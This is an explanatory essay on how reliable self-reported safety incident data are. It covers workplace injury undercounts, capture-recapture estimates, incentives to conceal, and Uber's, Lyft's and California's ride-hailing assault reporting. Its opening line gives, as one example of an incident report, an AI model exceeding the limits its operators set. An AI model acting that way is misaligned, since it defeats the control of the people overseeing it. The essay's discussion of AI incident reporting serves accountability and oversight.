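# How reliable self-reported safety incident data are, and what mandatory reporting and independent checks add

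## From incident to published number

Self-reported safety incident data are counts or descriptions of harmful or dangerous events, reported by the organisation whose product or service was involved. Examples include a factory's injury log, the crash reports that car makers send to a regulator, the assault figures that a ride-hailing company publishes, and an AI developer's account of a model that exceeded the limits its operators had set. Regulators use such data to decide where to inspect, and customers and investors use them, when they can see them, to compare companies' safety. Often no other source is as detailed, because the company runs the sensors and complaint lines and employs the people who were present. But the company may also lose customers or lawsuits when the count rises.

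Workplace safety researchers have spent decades comparing employers' injury logs with hospital, insurance and survey records to see how far the reported figures can be trusted. Many of their methods can be used in other fields. Their work also shows that a count can be badly wrong even if nobody lied, because an incident has to go through several people before it is counted and can be lost at any step.

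### The steps, and what drops out

Someone first has to notice the event. The company then has to record it, categorize it (injury or first aid, assault or rudeness) and decide whether it meets the reporting threshold, which is the severity or type of event at which reporting or publication begins. Events that meet the threshold go into a filing, usually to a regulator, and then somebody publishes a total. The total may appear alone or with exposure, which is the amount of activity, such as trips or miles. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate.

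Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, traced the path from injury to published number for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly injury survey, which relies on logs that employers keep under federal workplace-safety rules. A worker has to realise that she is hurt, connect the injury with her job, and decide that telling a supervisor is worth the trouble. The supervisor then has to believe her. The injury goes into the log only if it leads to a day off, lighter duties or medical treatment, and it enters the survey only if the Bureau's sample includes that log.

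Azaroff and colleagues call each of these points a filter, and a very large share of cases can be lost at the early ones. In one study they review, of 98 employees at several industrial facilities, more than 85% had a work-related illness or injury and fewer than 5% had officially reported one. Some feared discipline or a reputation for complaining. The company also aimed for zero reported injuries and rewarded low numbers. In other industries, machines detect some incidents, though unevenly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, warns that the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts the company.

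A company that knows of an injury may still leave it out of the count. Researchers randomly sampled 416 cases from the health records of 16 semiconductor sites, all belonging to large companies that Azaroff and colleagues describe as exceptionally committed to record keeping. Of these cases, 101 met the federal criteria for the injury log, but only 61 of those were logged. Other workplaces used cruder methods. The human resources manager at a plastics plant applied a private threshold, counting an injury only if it led to a hospital stay, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments. A baseball-cap factory combined new injuries with old ones in a single report.

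Information can be lost at the last stage, publication. A company may publish only some of the categories it counts, as Uber has done with complaints of sexual assault and misconduct. A regulator may publish counts without the data needed to turn them into rates. When NHTSA first released crash reports on automated driving and driver assistance, it did not know how many vehicles were on the road or how many miles they had covered, because the manufacturers held those figures and did not report them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked the agency to require mileage reporting in a standard form.

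A simple identity puts the steps together. Let N be the number of events that occurred, d the share that the company notices, c the share of noticed events that it counts (records, puts in the relevant category and judges to be over the threshold), and f the share of counted events that reach publication. The published number R is then

R = N × d × c × f.

Two invented firms with the same exposure show how much can turn on the shares.

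| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Events that occurred (N) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share noticed (d) | 60% | 30% |
| Share of noticed events counted (c) | 50% | 25% |
| Share of counted events published (f) | 100% | 100% |
| Published number (R) | 300 | 150 |
| Published number as a share of N | 30% | 7.5% |

Firm B has twice as many events as firm A but reports half as many. If each firm ran 10 million trips, their safety reports would show 30 incidents per million trips at A and 15 at B, when the true rates are 100 and 200. Dividing by exposure is necessary for a fair comparison, but here it doesn't correct the ranking. Comparisons over time have the same problem. If firm A buys better sensors and d goes from 60% to 90%, its published number rises from 300 to 450 even though its service is exactly as safe as before.

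A reader can compare two firms, or two years, without knowing the actual shares if she has good reason to think that the product d × c × f is the same for both. This is less demanding than a full count, but it is still a lot to assume about rival companies with different sensors and definitions.

The identity treats R as a count of distinct, genuine events, but real data contain duplicates. NHTSA cautions that several reports of one crash may inflate its totals when the reports lack the detail needed to match them. The shares also vary with severity. Azaroff and colleagues, citing the Australian researchers whose filter model they adapted, note that the injuries left after each filter will be fewer and more severe. A company may therefore publish most of the deaths but few of the bruises. Comparisons of deaths are usually more reliable than comparisons of all incidents, although US systems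 have undercounted even deaths at work.

### Four parts of reliability

Completeness is the share of actual incidents that appear in the data, or d × c × f when there are no duplicates. Users also need the data to be accurate, timely and comparable. Accurate entries describe the events correctly, and timely ones appear soon enough to act on. Figures from different companies or years are comparable if they count the same things in the same way and, where they are rates, divide by the same kind of exposure. *Tribal Crash Reporting Toolkit* (DeFisher, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), a quality-control manual that NHTSA published for Tribal governments, uses nearly the same list, describing timeliness, accuracy, completeness and uniformity as critical to making crash data reliable for decisions.

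Data can be complete and still inaccurate. In their manual, DeFisher and colleagues describe a state that renumbered the truck types on its crash form, changing code 04 from enclosed van to concrete mixer. Every crash was still recorded, but officers used to the old form kept writing 04 for vans. In the manual's example figures, concrete mixers rise from 4% to 12% of trucks in a year, while vans fall from 12% to 4%. The analysts noticed the swap before publishing their annual summary, but only because they routinely compared each year's figures with the previous year's.

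The manual also gives a quick test for missing reports. In several states, about a quarter of reported crashes involve an injury or a death, and the rest involve only property damage. If 1,950 of a police force's 3,000 reports (65%) involve injury or death, the most likely explanation is that its officers are not writing up minor crashes. But the test needs a reliable expected ratio, and it can detect only uneven losses, so a force that lost half of its serious reports and half of its minor ones would pass.

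Timeliness is often overlooked, though it is easy to measure as the number of days between an event and its entry in the database. Slow filing makes the most recent months look safer than they were until the backlog clears. But filing quickly can make reports less accurate, since a company may not know within a few days what went wrong. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, suggest requiring companies to report severe AI incidents in phases, with a short report soon after discovery that they can amend once they have investigated.

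### Estimating the missing events from two lists

Nobody can read N off a company's own records, but a second, overlapping list allows an estimate. The method, capture–recapture, comes from wildlife biology and demography. Let n1 be the number of events on the company's list, n2 the number on another list, such as the police's, and m the number on both. If the police list is a fair sample of all events, the company's share of the police list should be about the same as its share of everything. So m/n2 ≈ n1/N, which gives

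N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

If a company lists 200 events and the police list 100, with 40 on both lists, the company has recorded 40% of the police's events. If it also recorded 40% of all events, the total is 500. The two lists together contain 260 different events, so the other 240 are on neither list.

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied this method to real injury records. They linked cases in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which employers fill in, to workers' compensation claims (insurance claims for injuries at work) in six US states for 1998–2001. In Washington State, the survey accounted for 110,312 injuries with lost working time and the compensation system for 200,254, with 104,664 in both. The formula gives a total of about 211,000 injuries, of which the survey captured 52%. After adjustment for factors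 such as age, industry and type of injury, the survey's share ranged from 51% in New Mexico to 76% in West Virginia.

The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an event's presence on one has no bearing on its chance of appearing on the other. If events that reach the company's list are also more likely to reach the police, the overlap m is too large, the estimate of N is too small, and the company's list looks more complete than it is. In the example above, an overlap of 80 instead of 40 would cut the estimate from 500 events to 250 and make the company's list appear 80% complete. Conversely, if a company settles minor collisions on the spot and the police never hear of them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

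Differences in severity are enough to make two lists statistically dependent, even when the people who keep them work separately. Suppose there are 100 serious events and 900 minor ones, and each list holds 90% of the serious events and 10% of the minor ones. Each list then has 180 events, and 90 of them would be on both by chance alone (81 serious and 9 minor). The formula estimates 360 events in total instead of the actual 1,000, so each list appears half complete when it holds 18% of the events. Separate estimates for serious and minor events would correct this, provided that severity was recorded and nothing else affects an event's chance of appearing on a list.

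Boden and Ozonoff expected their lists to overlap more than independent lists would. The same person in a workplace may fill in the survey and file the compensation claims, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will very rarely reach either. The strength of this dependence can't be estimated from two lists alone, so Boden and Ozonoff tried several values. Assuming independence, they estimated that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries across the six states. If the odds of reaching the compensation system were five times as high for injuries in the survey as for injuries outside it, the estimate rose above 610,000. With this kind of dependence, the simple formula gives a minimum for the number of missing events, which is often sufficient to show under-reporting.

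Record matching and the definition of an event are also weak points. If an analyst fails to recognise the same event on both lists, m is too small and N too large. Nestoriak and Pierce (2009) re-examined Boden and Ozonoff's comparison in *Comparing Workers' Compensation claims with establishments' responses to the SOII*, and researchers have disagreed about the size of the survey's undercount. BLS acknowledges that some studies find a substantial undercount and others a small one, and notes that the studies that find an undercount find gaps in both sources. In *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, BLS also explains that its survey is meant to count only injuries that meet the federal recording rules, as employers identify them. The full burden of work-related harm is larger, so the survey could be complete for recordable injuries and still leave out much of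 that burden.

### When reporting pays

Incidents go unreported partly because sensors are poor and clerks are busy, and partly because companies stand to lose by reporting them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model the second cause. In their model, someone who has caused harm can either report it and pay a guaranteed sanction r, or keep quiet and face a probability p of an inspection that leads to a larger sanction s. He reports only if r is no more than p × s.

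For a company with an incident on its hands, let C be everything that reporting will cost it, including fines, lawsuits and lost business. If it conceals the incident and somebody finds out, it pays C anyway and a penalty F for the concealment on top. The expected cost of silence is p(C + F). Reporting pays when C ≤ p(C + F), which rearranges to

F ≥ C(1 − p)/p.

If C is $10 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the penalty for concealment has to be at least $90 million. The minimum falls to $10 million if the chance is one in two, and rises to $990 million if it is one in a hundred. Legislatures tend to cap fines, and for a given fine F, reporting pays only if the chance of discovery, p, is at least C/(C + F). A fine of $1 million would get this $10 million incident reported only if the chance of discovery were at least about 91%.

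In this model, self-reporting saves a regulator money because it doesn't need to inspect those who have confessed. Inspection is still necessary, because a penalty for concealment has no effect if p, the probability of inspection, is zero. When Kaplow and Shavell allow for harms of different sizes, the best scheme has the highest inspection rate for those who report no harm. They also thought that real incentives to report were frequently weak, because the law often reduced penalties only modestly for those who came forward.

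Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why companies fail to report. The discount for reporting may be too small. The company may misjudge the risk or not know that it has broken a rule, for instance because it doesn't realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Or it may know from its own circumstances that detection is unlikely. In this last case, if the company reports only the incidents that had outside witnesses, its list will closely match the police's, and the two-list estimate will overstate how complete the company's reporting is.

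The model leaves out reputation, which can work in either direction. A company caught hiding an incident may suffer far more from the scandal than from any fine, which adds to F. But a company that reports while its rivals stay silent looks more dangerous than they do. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a collective action problem among AI developers, each of which has reason to hold back its incidents if it can't trust competitors to share theirs. The model also leaves out that some managers report because they think they should, and that employees may speak out, which raises p by an amount the company can't easily estimate.

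A less obvious omission is that the formula treats the company as a single decision-maker that already knows about the incident. In practice, the decision to report may fall to a supervisor whose bonus depends on a low injury rate, even if the company as a whole would gain from reporting. And if the penalty applies only to incidents the company knew about, the company can protect itself by finding out about fewer of them. A heavy fine for concealment might then raise c but lower d, so its effect on the published number is uncertain.

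### Types of reporting regime

Under a voluntary regime, the company decides what to report and when, and it can stop reporting. A mandate is a legal duty to report specified incidents to a public body, with a deadline and a penalty for noncompliance. Independent verification is a check by someone the company does not control, who has their own records or measurements, or full access to the company's. It can accompany voluntary or mandatory reports, but many mandates do not include it.

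A mandate supplies the F in the incentive model, and some evidence suggests that this can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. The wording of the reporting threshold also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Both figures measure harm to consumers, so they are relevant to deterrence but give little indication of how many breaches went unreported.

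Mandatory reporting has a mixed record on completeness. Azaroff and colleagues report that Massachusetts doctors, who were legally required to report work-related carpal tunnel syndrome, supplied only a quarter of the 4,836 cases that the state's health department documented over five years. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator. At least ten other systems supplement the main reporting system, so the high figure may be due more to the number of people able to report a collision than to any single duty to report.

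Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm and leaves out near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. That excludes most incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim describe, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Voluntary channels usually collect the harmless ones, on the theory that people will report their own close calls only if they expect no punishment. Wei and Heim find that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because fines that enforce accountability also discourage the reports needed for learning.

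Independent verification raises p, but how much it adds depends on which records the checker uses. A classification audit, in which an outsider checks that recorded incidents are in the right category, starts from the company's own records. It can correct errors in c but can't find events that the company never noticed or never wrote down, so a list that is 10% complete could still pass. To test completeness, the checker needs a second source, such as hospital records, police reports or sensor data. For audits of AI developers, Avin and colleagues add that people must have grounds to trust the auditor and that a failed audit must have real consequences.

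Who can read a report is separate from whether the law requires it. A company can publish its figures voluntarily, and a law can require a filing that only the regulator sees. Confidential reporting, as used for pilots' reports in US aviation, also protects the reporter's identity and largely prevents the report from being used for punishment. In the incentive model, this lowers C. Anonymous reporting, in which not even the recipient knows the source, protects the reporter more fully, but Wei and Heim point out that it makes follow-up difficult or impossible.

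Confidential filing can give a regulator a nearly complete record while the public sees almost none of it. It also limits who can check the numbers, because the two-list estimate requires matching individual cases, with their dates and places, and published totals don't include those details. Boden and Ozonoff could match cases only because the Bureau and the states gave them the case records under strict confidentiality rules.

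## Uber's and Lyft's voluntary safety reports

Uber and Lyft, which carry the vast majority of ride-hailing passengers in the United States, publish counts of sexual assaults and deaths connected with their trips, though no federal law requires them to. Uber said in 2018 that it would start, and it released its first report, covering 2017 and 2018, in December 2019. It released a second in June 2022, covering 2019 and 2020, and a third in August 2024, covering 2021 and 2022. Lyft made the same promise soon after Uber but had published nothing when Uber's first report appeared (Fortune, 2019). Lyft's most recent report covers 2020 to 2022.

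These reports are a useful test of voluntary disclosure because a lawsuit later led Uber to hand over a much larger count for the same six years.

### From complaint to category

Uber's and Lyft's data come from complaints. Drivers and passengers submit most of these directly, and the companies collect others from third parties such as police forces and insurers, according to *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) study for Congress. Uber's staff classify each complaint using the survivor's statement or, if the survivor can't or won't give one, Uber's review of the other facts. They do not try to establish whether the incident happened, and Uber says it takes no position on this. The published figure can therefore include false reports, and it leaves out incidents that nobody reported.

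Uber developed its sorting scheme with RALIANCE, a national partnership against sexual violence, and two other organisations. Lyft uses it too. The scheme, or taxonomy, has 21 categories: ten kinds of sexual assault and eleven of sexual misconduct, which run from staring and flirtatious remarks up to indecent exposure and verbal threats of assault. The safety reports give figures for the five most serious kinds of assault, all of them acts without consent:

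- sexual penetration
- an attempt at penetration
- touching a sexual part of the body
- kissing a sexual part of the body
- kissing any other part of the body

The other five kinds of assault, such as an attempt to kiss a sexual body part, fall below the reporting threshold, as does all misconduct. Uber's first report set a higher threshold for physical assaults and car crashes, counting them only if somebody died. KQED noted that the nonfatal injuries it left out were likely far more numerous than the deaths. The report also excluded food delivery and every country except the United States. New America's *Breaking Down Uber’s First Safety Transparency Report* urged the company to change both exclusions.

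Within these limits, Uber disclosed nearly 6,000 reports of serious sexual assault for 2017–2018, 3,824 for 2019–2020 and 2,717 for 2021–2022. It prefers to cite the rate per trip, which is reasonable because rides fell by as much as 80% during the pandemic. Uber says the rate was 38% lower in its second report than in its first, and that it fell 44% between 2017 and 2022.

Those falls are evidence of safer trips only if passengers remained as willing to complain throughout the period and staff sorted complaints the same way. The pandemic also changed who was travelling and when. Uber's analysts had found that attacks cluster late at night around bars, so the rate could fall in a year when people had fewer nights out, even if the service was no safer. This explanation is weaker for 2022, when many more people were going out again.

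The figures are also old when they are published. When Uber released its third report in August 2024, the earliest incidents in it were more than three and a half years old. Uber told GAO that its next report would come out by the end of 2026, and Lyft had not announced a date for its own. As of October 2026, Uber's next report does not appear to be out, so the public doesn't have the company's count of serious assaults for any year after 2022.

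### Two totals for the same six years

In August 2025 the New York Times reported, based on sealed records from the lawsuits against Uber, that 400,181 US trips between 2017 and 2022 had led to reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct, roughly one every eight minutes (Steel, 2025, *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem*). Uber's three safety reports for those years contained 12,522 reports of serious sexual assault but did not give the total across all categories.

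Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied in a statement to the newspaper and in a company post on the same day. In the post, *Uber's record on safety is clear* (Nilles, 2025), she denied that Uber had hidden 400,000 sexual assaults. She said about 75% of the reports were "less serious", such as comments on someone's appearance, flirting or explicit language. Most had not been vetted like Uber's published figures, so they could include mistakes, wrong categories and false claims from people seeking refunds. She said Uber published the five most serious categories because they were the least subjective and staff could classify them consistently. She also said the reports were rare, at 0.006% of 6.3 billion trips.

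She added that Uber keeps track of the reports it doesn't publish, and may ban a driver or rider who attracts several of them.

Much of this is fair. The 12,522 total counts vetted reports in five categories, while the 400,181 total counts trips that led to a report in any category, mostly before vetting. Neither is a count of assaults, and the difference between them is not the number of assaults Uber concealed. Uber had also disclosed that it published only five of its 21 categories, so a careful reader of the safety reports knew that some data were missing, though not how much.

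But if about 75% of the 400,181 reports were less serious, as Uber replied, the other 25%, or roughly 100,000, were more serious. That is eight times the number Uber published. False or misfiled reports could explain the whole difference only if they made up seven in every eight of those 100,000, and Uber has not claimed anything like that. The reporting threshold is a more likely explanation. Steel notes that the unpublished categories include masturbation and threats of sexual violence, which few passengers would regard as minor.

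The figure of 100,000 is still uncertain because Uber rounded its percentage, the underlying reports are largely unvetted, and the company has not said how it distinguishes serious reports from less serious ones.

In the reply, Nilles puts the most serious reports at one in 5 million trips, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Uber published 12,522 reports over 6.3 billion trips, or about one in 500,000. A rate of one in 5 million would mean about 1,260 reports, so her figure must either cover a narrower group that the post doesn't define or be a mistake.

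The objection that some categories are subjective has some merit. Two employees may well disagree about whether a remark was flirtatious or explicit, and a company that made complaining easy would collect more such reports than its rivals. That is a good reason to report the less certain categories separately, with a warning, but a weaker reason to publish no total at all, especially now that Lyft has published one.

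### What Lyft added in 2026

Lyft's safety report contained 1,752 reports in the five most serious categories for 2021 and 2022. In May 2026 the company put figures for the remaining categories on its website, and they came to 75,693. GAO breaks this down into 6,720 reports of other kinds of sexual assault and 68,651 of sexual misconduct. (That leaves 322 over. Lyft also published two categories for unspecified assault and misconduct, which may account for them.)

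These figures let readers measure for the first time how much the five-category threshold leaves out. The taxonomy classes 8,472 reports (1,752 plus 6,720) as sexual assault rather than misconduct. Lyft's safety report had included about a fifth of them.

| | Uber, 2017–2022 | Lyft, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in safety reports (five categories) | 12,522 | 1,752 |
| All categories | 400,181 trips with a report | 77,445 reports |
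| Safety-report figure as a share of all categories | 3.1% | 2.3% |

The similar shares suggest that the gap at Uber came more from the threshold, which both companies used, than from anything specific to Uber's records. They also allow a rough guess at how many of Uber's reports were of sexual assault, which Uber has never published. About 11% of Lyft's reports fall into the ten sexual-assault categories. If Uber's mix were the same, about 44,000 of its 400,181 reports would be of sexual assault, and most of the rest of the 100,000 would be serious misconduct such as exposure and threats. Uber's mix may be different, and only Uber can confirm whether it is.

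Lyft released the extra figures while GAO was studying the industry, after first declining to supply them. Congress had ordered the study in Sami's Law, named after Sami Josephson, who was murdered in 2019 by a man posing as a ride-hailing driver. The law calls for GAO to report every two years on assaults against drivers and passengers. But there is still no federal requirement to collect the data, and GAO concluded in February 2024 that the available sources were not enough to determine the extent of the problem. For the 2026 report, it asked Uber, Lyft and a smaller company, HopSkipDrive, for data on all assaults from 2023 to 2025, including non-fatal physical ones. All three declined to provide more than they had published. Uber said it needed to finish its quality checks first.

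HopSkipDrive's published figures show that a rate can be accurate but give little information. For each year from 2021 to 2025, the company reported that 0.000% of rides involved serious sexual assaults. It confirmed to GAO that the actual number of assaults was zero for 2021 and 2022, but did not confirm this for the later years. Any rate below one in 200,000 rides appears as 0.000% when rounded to three decimal places. Lyft's 2022 rate for the five serious categories, 0.00019% based on 1,038 reports, would also have appeared as 0.000%.

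### What RALIANCE's audit could find

GAO reports that RALIANCE, an outside body, audited how Uber, Lyft and HopSkipDrive had applied the taxonomy to the data in their safety reports. This classification audit matters because recording attempted penetration as unwanted touching distorts the figures, and a specialist in sexual violence is well placed to notice such errors.

The audit could not show how many assaults had taken place, because RALIANCE reviewed only complaints that had already reached the companies. It also did not test whether five was the right number of categories. RALIANCE had helped design the taxonomy, so it was well qualified to judge whether staff were following it but less independent in judging the taxonomy itself.

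If staff wrongly filed a serious assault as misconduct, it would be missing from the published data, and an auditor who examined only the five published categories would miss it too. GAO describes the audit as covering the information in the safety reports, so it is unclear whether RALIANCE also sampled complaints from the other 16 categories.

Uber had roughly 388,000 reports outside its published figures, so even a low error rate among them would matter. If 1% were misclassified serious assaults, correcting them would add nearly 3,900 cases to the published 12,522, an increase of 31%. Nobody has shown that Uber made errors on this scale. An audit meant to rule them out would have to draw most of its sample from the unpublished reports.

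### Police records and national surveys

Police data are one possible check on the companies. GAO obtained figures from Los Angeles and Chicago, two cities whose police mark some crimes as connected with taxis or ride-hailing. In Chicago, it found ten sexual assaults connected with ride-hailing from 2023 to 2025, when companies reported about 268 million ride-hailing trips in the city.

Uber's published figures for 2017–2022 work out to one reported serious sexual assault per 500,000 trips. At that rate, 268 million trips would produce around 530 reports in the five most serious categories alone. Uber's rate had fallen by 2022, and Chicago may not be typical, but even half that number is more than 25 times the police count. The police category is also broader in some respects, since it includes public indecency and obscene phone calls.

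The company's data on sexual violence have gaps but are far more complete than the official data. Victims often don't go to the police, and GAO cites guilt, shame and the fear of not being believed as reasons. Of the cases that do reach the police, GAO could count only those that officers had verified and that were marked as connected with ride-hailing. The field for marking this is optional, and filling it in depends on the judgement of the officer or analyst. Chicago began recording ride-hailing crimes only in 2023.

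The Los Angeles police data have different gaps. GAO found 424 assaults there from 2021 to 2023, 372 physical and 52 sexual. The police have no code for taxi drivers who are suspects, and their analysts consider the code for passengers who are victims unreliable. Some cases have nothing to do with a trip, such as fights between a ride-hailing driver and another motorist. In 2024 the department changed its computer system, and the ride-hailing codes disappeared from the public data. It has since restored them for internal use but will not add them to the existing 2024 and 2025 records.

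Uber's data may understate passengers' share of sexual assault victims if many passengers don't report assaults to the company. Passengers made 56% of the sexual assault claims in Uber's first report, according to Fortune, and drivers made nearly all the rest. New America asked why drivers reported assaults at about the same rate as riders. In the Los Angeles police data, ride-hailing drivers were suspects in 40 sexual assaults and victims in 11. The years and definitions differ, and drivers may be less inclined than passengers to call the police. But drivers have more reason to complain to Uber, because their income depends on their standing with the company, whereas a passenger who has been assaulted may simply delete the app without reporting the assault.

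National surveys add little to the companies' reports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates from its yearly injury survey that taxi and ride-hailing drivers suffered 20 injuries from violence in 2023 and 2024, but the survey excludes the self-employed, including Uber's and Lyft's drivers. The estimate from the federal crime survey is 44,411 violent victimisations of taxi drivers from 2019 to 2024, plus or minus 25,720. That survey did not cover ride-hailing drivers until 2025. Neither survey gives a usable figure for passengers.

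Nor can an outsider apply the two-list method to police and company records, because the companies publish only totals.

Taxi companies disclose even less. None of the four that GAO approached publishes assault data, and two keep no database of assaults. One national firm, zTrip, said it had received three verified reports of sexual assault in five years. These figures can't show whether taxis are safer than Ubers, because a company that doesn't systematically collect complaints will have few to report. Nilles has a point when she says that Uber has disclosed more than almost anyone else, and it has drawn lawsuits and bad headlines that companies that disclose less have avoided.

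### The patterns that Uber left out

Uber's internal documents, as Steel describes them, also linked assaults to late nights, weekends, pickups near bars and intoxicated passengers. The offenders were mostly men with low ratings and earlier complaints. By 2017 Uber's data scientists were building a model with 43 predictors, including the number of bars near the pickup point and feedback about a "creepy driver". In a 2018 trial in Los Angeles, the resulting tool correctly predicted 15% of sexual assaults on Uber's basic service. By 2022 Uber had introduced it nationwide to help match drivers with riders.

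Executives decided to keep these patterns out of the safety reports. An internal presentation warned that publishing trends by day and time could have "serious business implications", including "less users in high peak times". But Nilles told the Times that the company had considered publishing the trends and decided not to because it did not want to scare people away from ride-hailing and so encourage them to drive drunk, walk home unsafely or end up stranded.

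Both reasons may have played a part. The public one has some merit, because a passenger who is afraid to take an Uber at 2 a.m. might drive drunk instead, and a drunk driver can kill several people. But Uber could have published the pattern alongside a comparison with the risk of drunk driving and let passengers decide. Someone who knows that the risk is concentrated in certain hours can share a ride with a friend or ask one to track the trip. A single national rate averages those hours with millions of lower-risk weekday trips, which makes a late-night trip from a bar look safer than it is.

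The decision divided the company. Some employees thought the first safety report played down the problem, and Tracey Breeden, then in charge of women's safety at Uber, refused to help publicize it.

### What the lawsuits have brought out

The 400,181 trips and the internal presentation became public through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can compel the other to produce documents and answer questions under oath. Uber helped make this possible in 2018, when it stopped forcing people with sexual assault claims into private arbitration. Thousands then sued in open court. By August 2026 there were more than 4,000 cases, according to Infobae's *¿Qué traía puesto?* (2026), a Spanish version of a later New York Times investigation.

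Unlike in a voluntary report, the company does not choose which categories to hand over in discovery. The 400,181 figure gave a fuller view of what Uber had recorded, but it still came from Uber's own database and left out assaults that passengers never reported. Some Uber employees believed these were common because victims were ashamed or afraid, or because the driver knew where they lived.

Litigation is also a slow and haphazard source. Many of the documents were under seal when the Times obtained them, and the figures it published ended more than two and a half years earlier. People who sue also face invasive scrutiny. Infobae describes a woman whose driver had pleaded guilty to raping her. Uber's lawyer asked her under oath what she had been wearing and whether she had ever had sex for money. In other cases the company's lawyers went through therapy notes and medical records. Such accounts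 may deter others from suing.

A settlement can end a case before its evidence is presented at trial. Uber lost the first two federal bellwether trials, test cases that help both sides judge what the remaining claims are worth. It then settled the next case before trial, as Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) reported in October.

In June 2026 the Police and Fire Retirement System of the City of Detroit, a pension fund that owns Uber shares, took up the same material in its *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), which sues Uber's directors and executives on the company's behalf. The suit relies on internal documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Officials Hit With Shareholder Suit Over Safety Issues* (2026), and its demands include an independent audit, according to Daily Journal's *Uber board sued by shareholders over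 sexual assault liability and compliance risks* (2026).

Three other funds filed a separate complaint on 22 July: the Louisiana Sheriffs' Pension & Relief Fund, the Boynton Beach General Employees' Pension Plan in Florida and the Steamfitters Local 449 Pension Fund in Pennsylvania. They allege that executives deliberately minimised the number of sexual misconduct reports from 2017 to 2022 to collect bonuses tied to safety. Jezebel's *New Lawsuit Accuses Uber of Deliberately Downplaying Its Sexual Assault Problem* shows that the allegation rests on the same gap between 12,522 and 400,181, which is consistent with deliberate minimising but doesn't prove it. Evidence of how Uber calculated the bonuses would be more informative, because executives had a personal financial interest in where the threshold was set if their safety pay depended on the published rate.

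None of these cases seems to have produced a public total for the years after 2022, although Steel reports that the court records suggest an increase. California requires ride-hailing companies to report assaults to its regulator every year, but the regulator was still not publishing the reports in October 2026, when San Francisco officials again called for their release (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

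## California's mandatory ride-hailing reports

California requires Uber and Lyft to report assaults to the state. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities and some passenger carriers, legalised ride-hailing in 2013, before any other agency in the country. To operate, every company has had to file an annual report since 2014. The reports are sets of spreadsheets on trips, miles and hours driven, collisions, drunk-driving complaints, police citations, and assaults and harassment. A company official must attest to their accuracy under penalty of perjury, and a company that doesn't comply can lose its permit.

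California's commission let ride-hailing companies decide much of what to count in their mandatory reports. This undercut the main advantage of mandatory reporting over voluntary reporting, which is that the state decides what companies must count. The filings were secret, so for years no outsider could notice the problem.

### Footnote 42

The reports were secret because of footnote 42, a single sentence in the 2013 rules that let companies file confidentially. The nonprofit San Francisco Public Press reported in *California Failed to Consistently Track Ride Hailing Harassment and Assault Complaints* (2021) that the commission added the footnote without first notifying the public. California's political ethics agency later found that some of the industry's lobbying at the time was illegal.

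San Francisco's transport agencies and airport also asked for the reports, as did agencies in Los Angeles, San Diego and Berkeley, but the commission refused them all, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In 2017, San Francisco's city attorney instead subpoenaed Uber and Lyft for records on driving practices and disability access. Lyft agreed to hand over operating data in confidence. Uber complied only after losing at trial and on appeal, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *CPUC follows San Francisco's urging to make Uber, Lyft data public*.

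In March 2020, two months after the Public Press exposed the footnote's origins, the commission voted to end the blanket secrecy. It reasoned that the industry had matured and had little viable competition, that the public's interest in the data had grown, and that the commission's own standards for confidential filing had become stricter. From then on, a company that wanted to withhold part of a report had to file a motion justifying the request 90 days before the deadline.

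Even so, the Public Press needed a public-records request and eight months to obtain redacted copies of the 2020 reports, which it received on 20 September 2021. They were the first the commission had released. In them, Lyft had filed nearly 12 times as many entries for assaults, threats and harassment as Uber, its much larger rival. On 22 September the commission wrote to both companies to ask what definitions they had used for the past five years. Loretta Lynch, a former president of the commission, asked who was reading the reports that companies filed.

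### One template, two readings

The commission had given both companies the same spreadsheet template. Its title limited it to drivers "suspended or deactivated" for assaulting, threatening or harassing someone, but its instructions listed 48 examples of conduct to report in a single field. These included arguments, racist comments and making a passenger uncomfortable, as well as rape. Uber followed the title and reported 1,573 drivers it had suspended or removed, while Lyft used the list of examples and filed 18,178 entries.

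Lyft told the Public Press that it had read the definitions as broadly as it could, to "err on the side of transparency". It had also counted some incidents more than once. If a passenger complained by email and again through the app, Lyft filed both complaints. If staff first classed an incident as physical assault and later as harassment, Lyft filed one report under each category. It declined to say how many separate incidents there were. Lyft did not mention the duplicates or the broad reading in the explanation it sent to the commission with the data.

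The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local planning body, analysed the same reports in a 2023 study. According to the study's summary, Lyft reported 30 times as many assaults and harassments per trip as Uber. The authority took this as a sign that the companies might be reporting incidents differently, rather than as evidence that Lyft was 30 times as dangerous.

The 30-fold gap also depends on which trip count is used. Lyft's filings contained two totals for completed trips in California, one 49.7 million (81%) higher than the other, which implies totals of about 61 million and 111 million. The 30-fold gap matches the lower total, and using the higher total reduces it to about 17-fold. Uber's two totals differed by only 6%.

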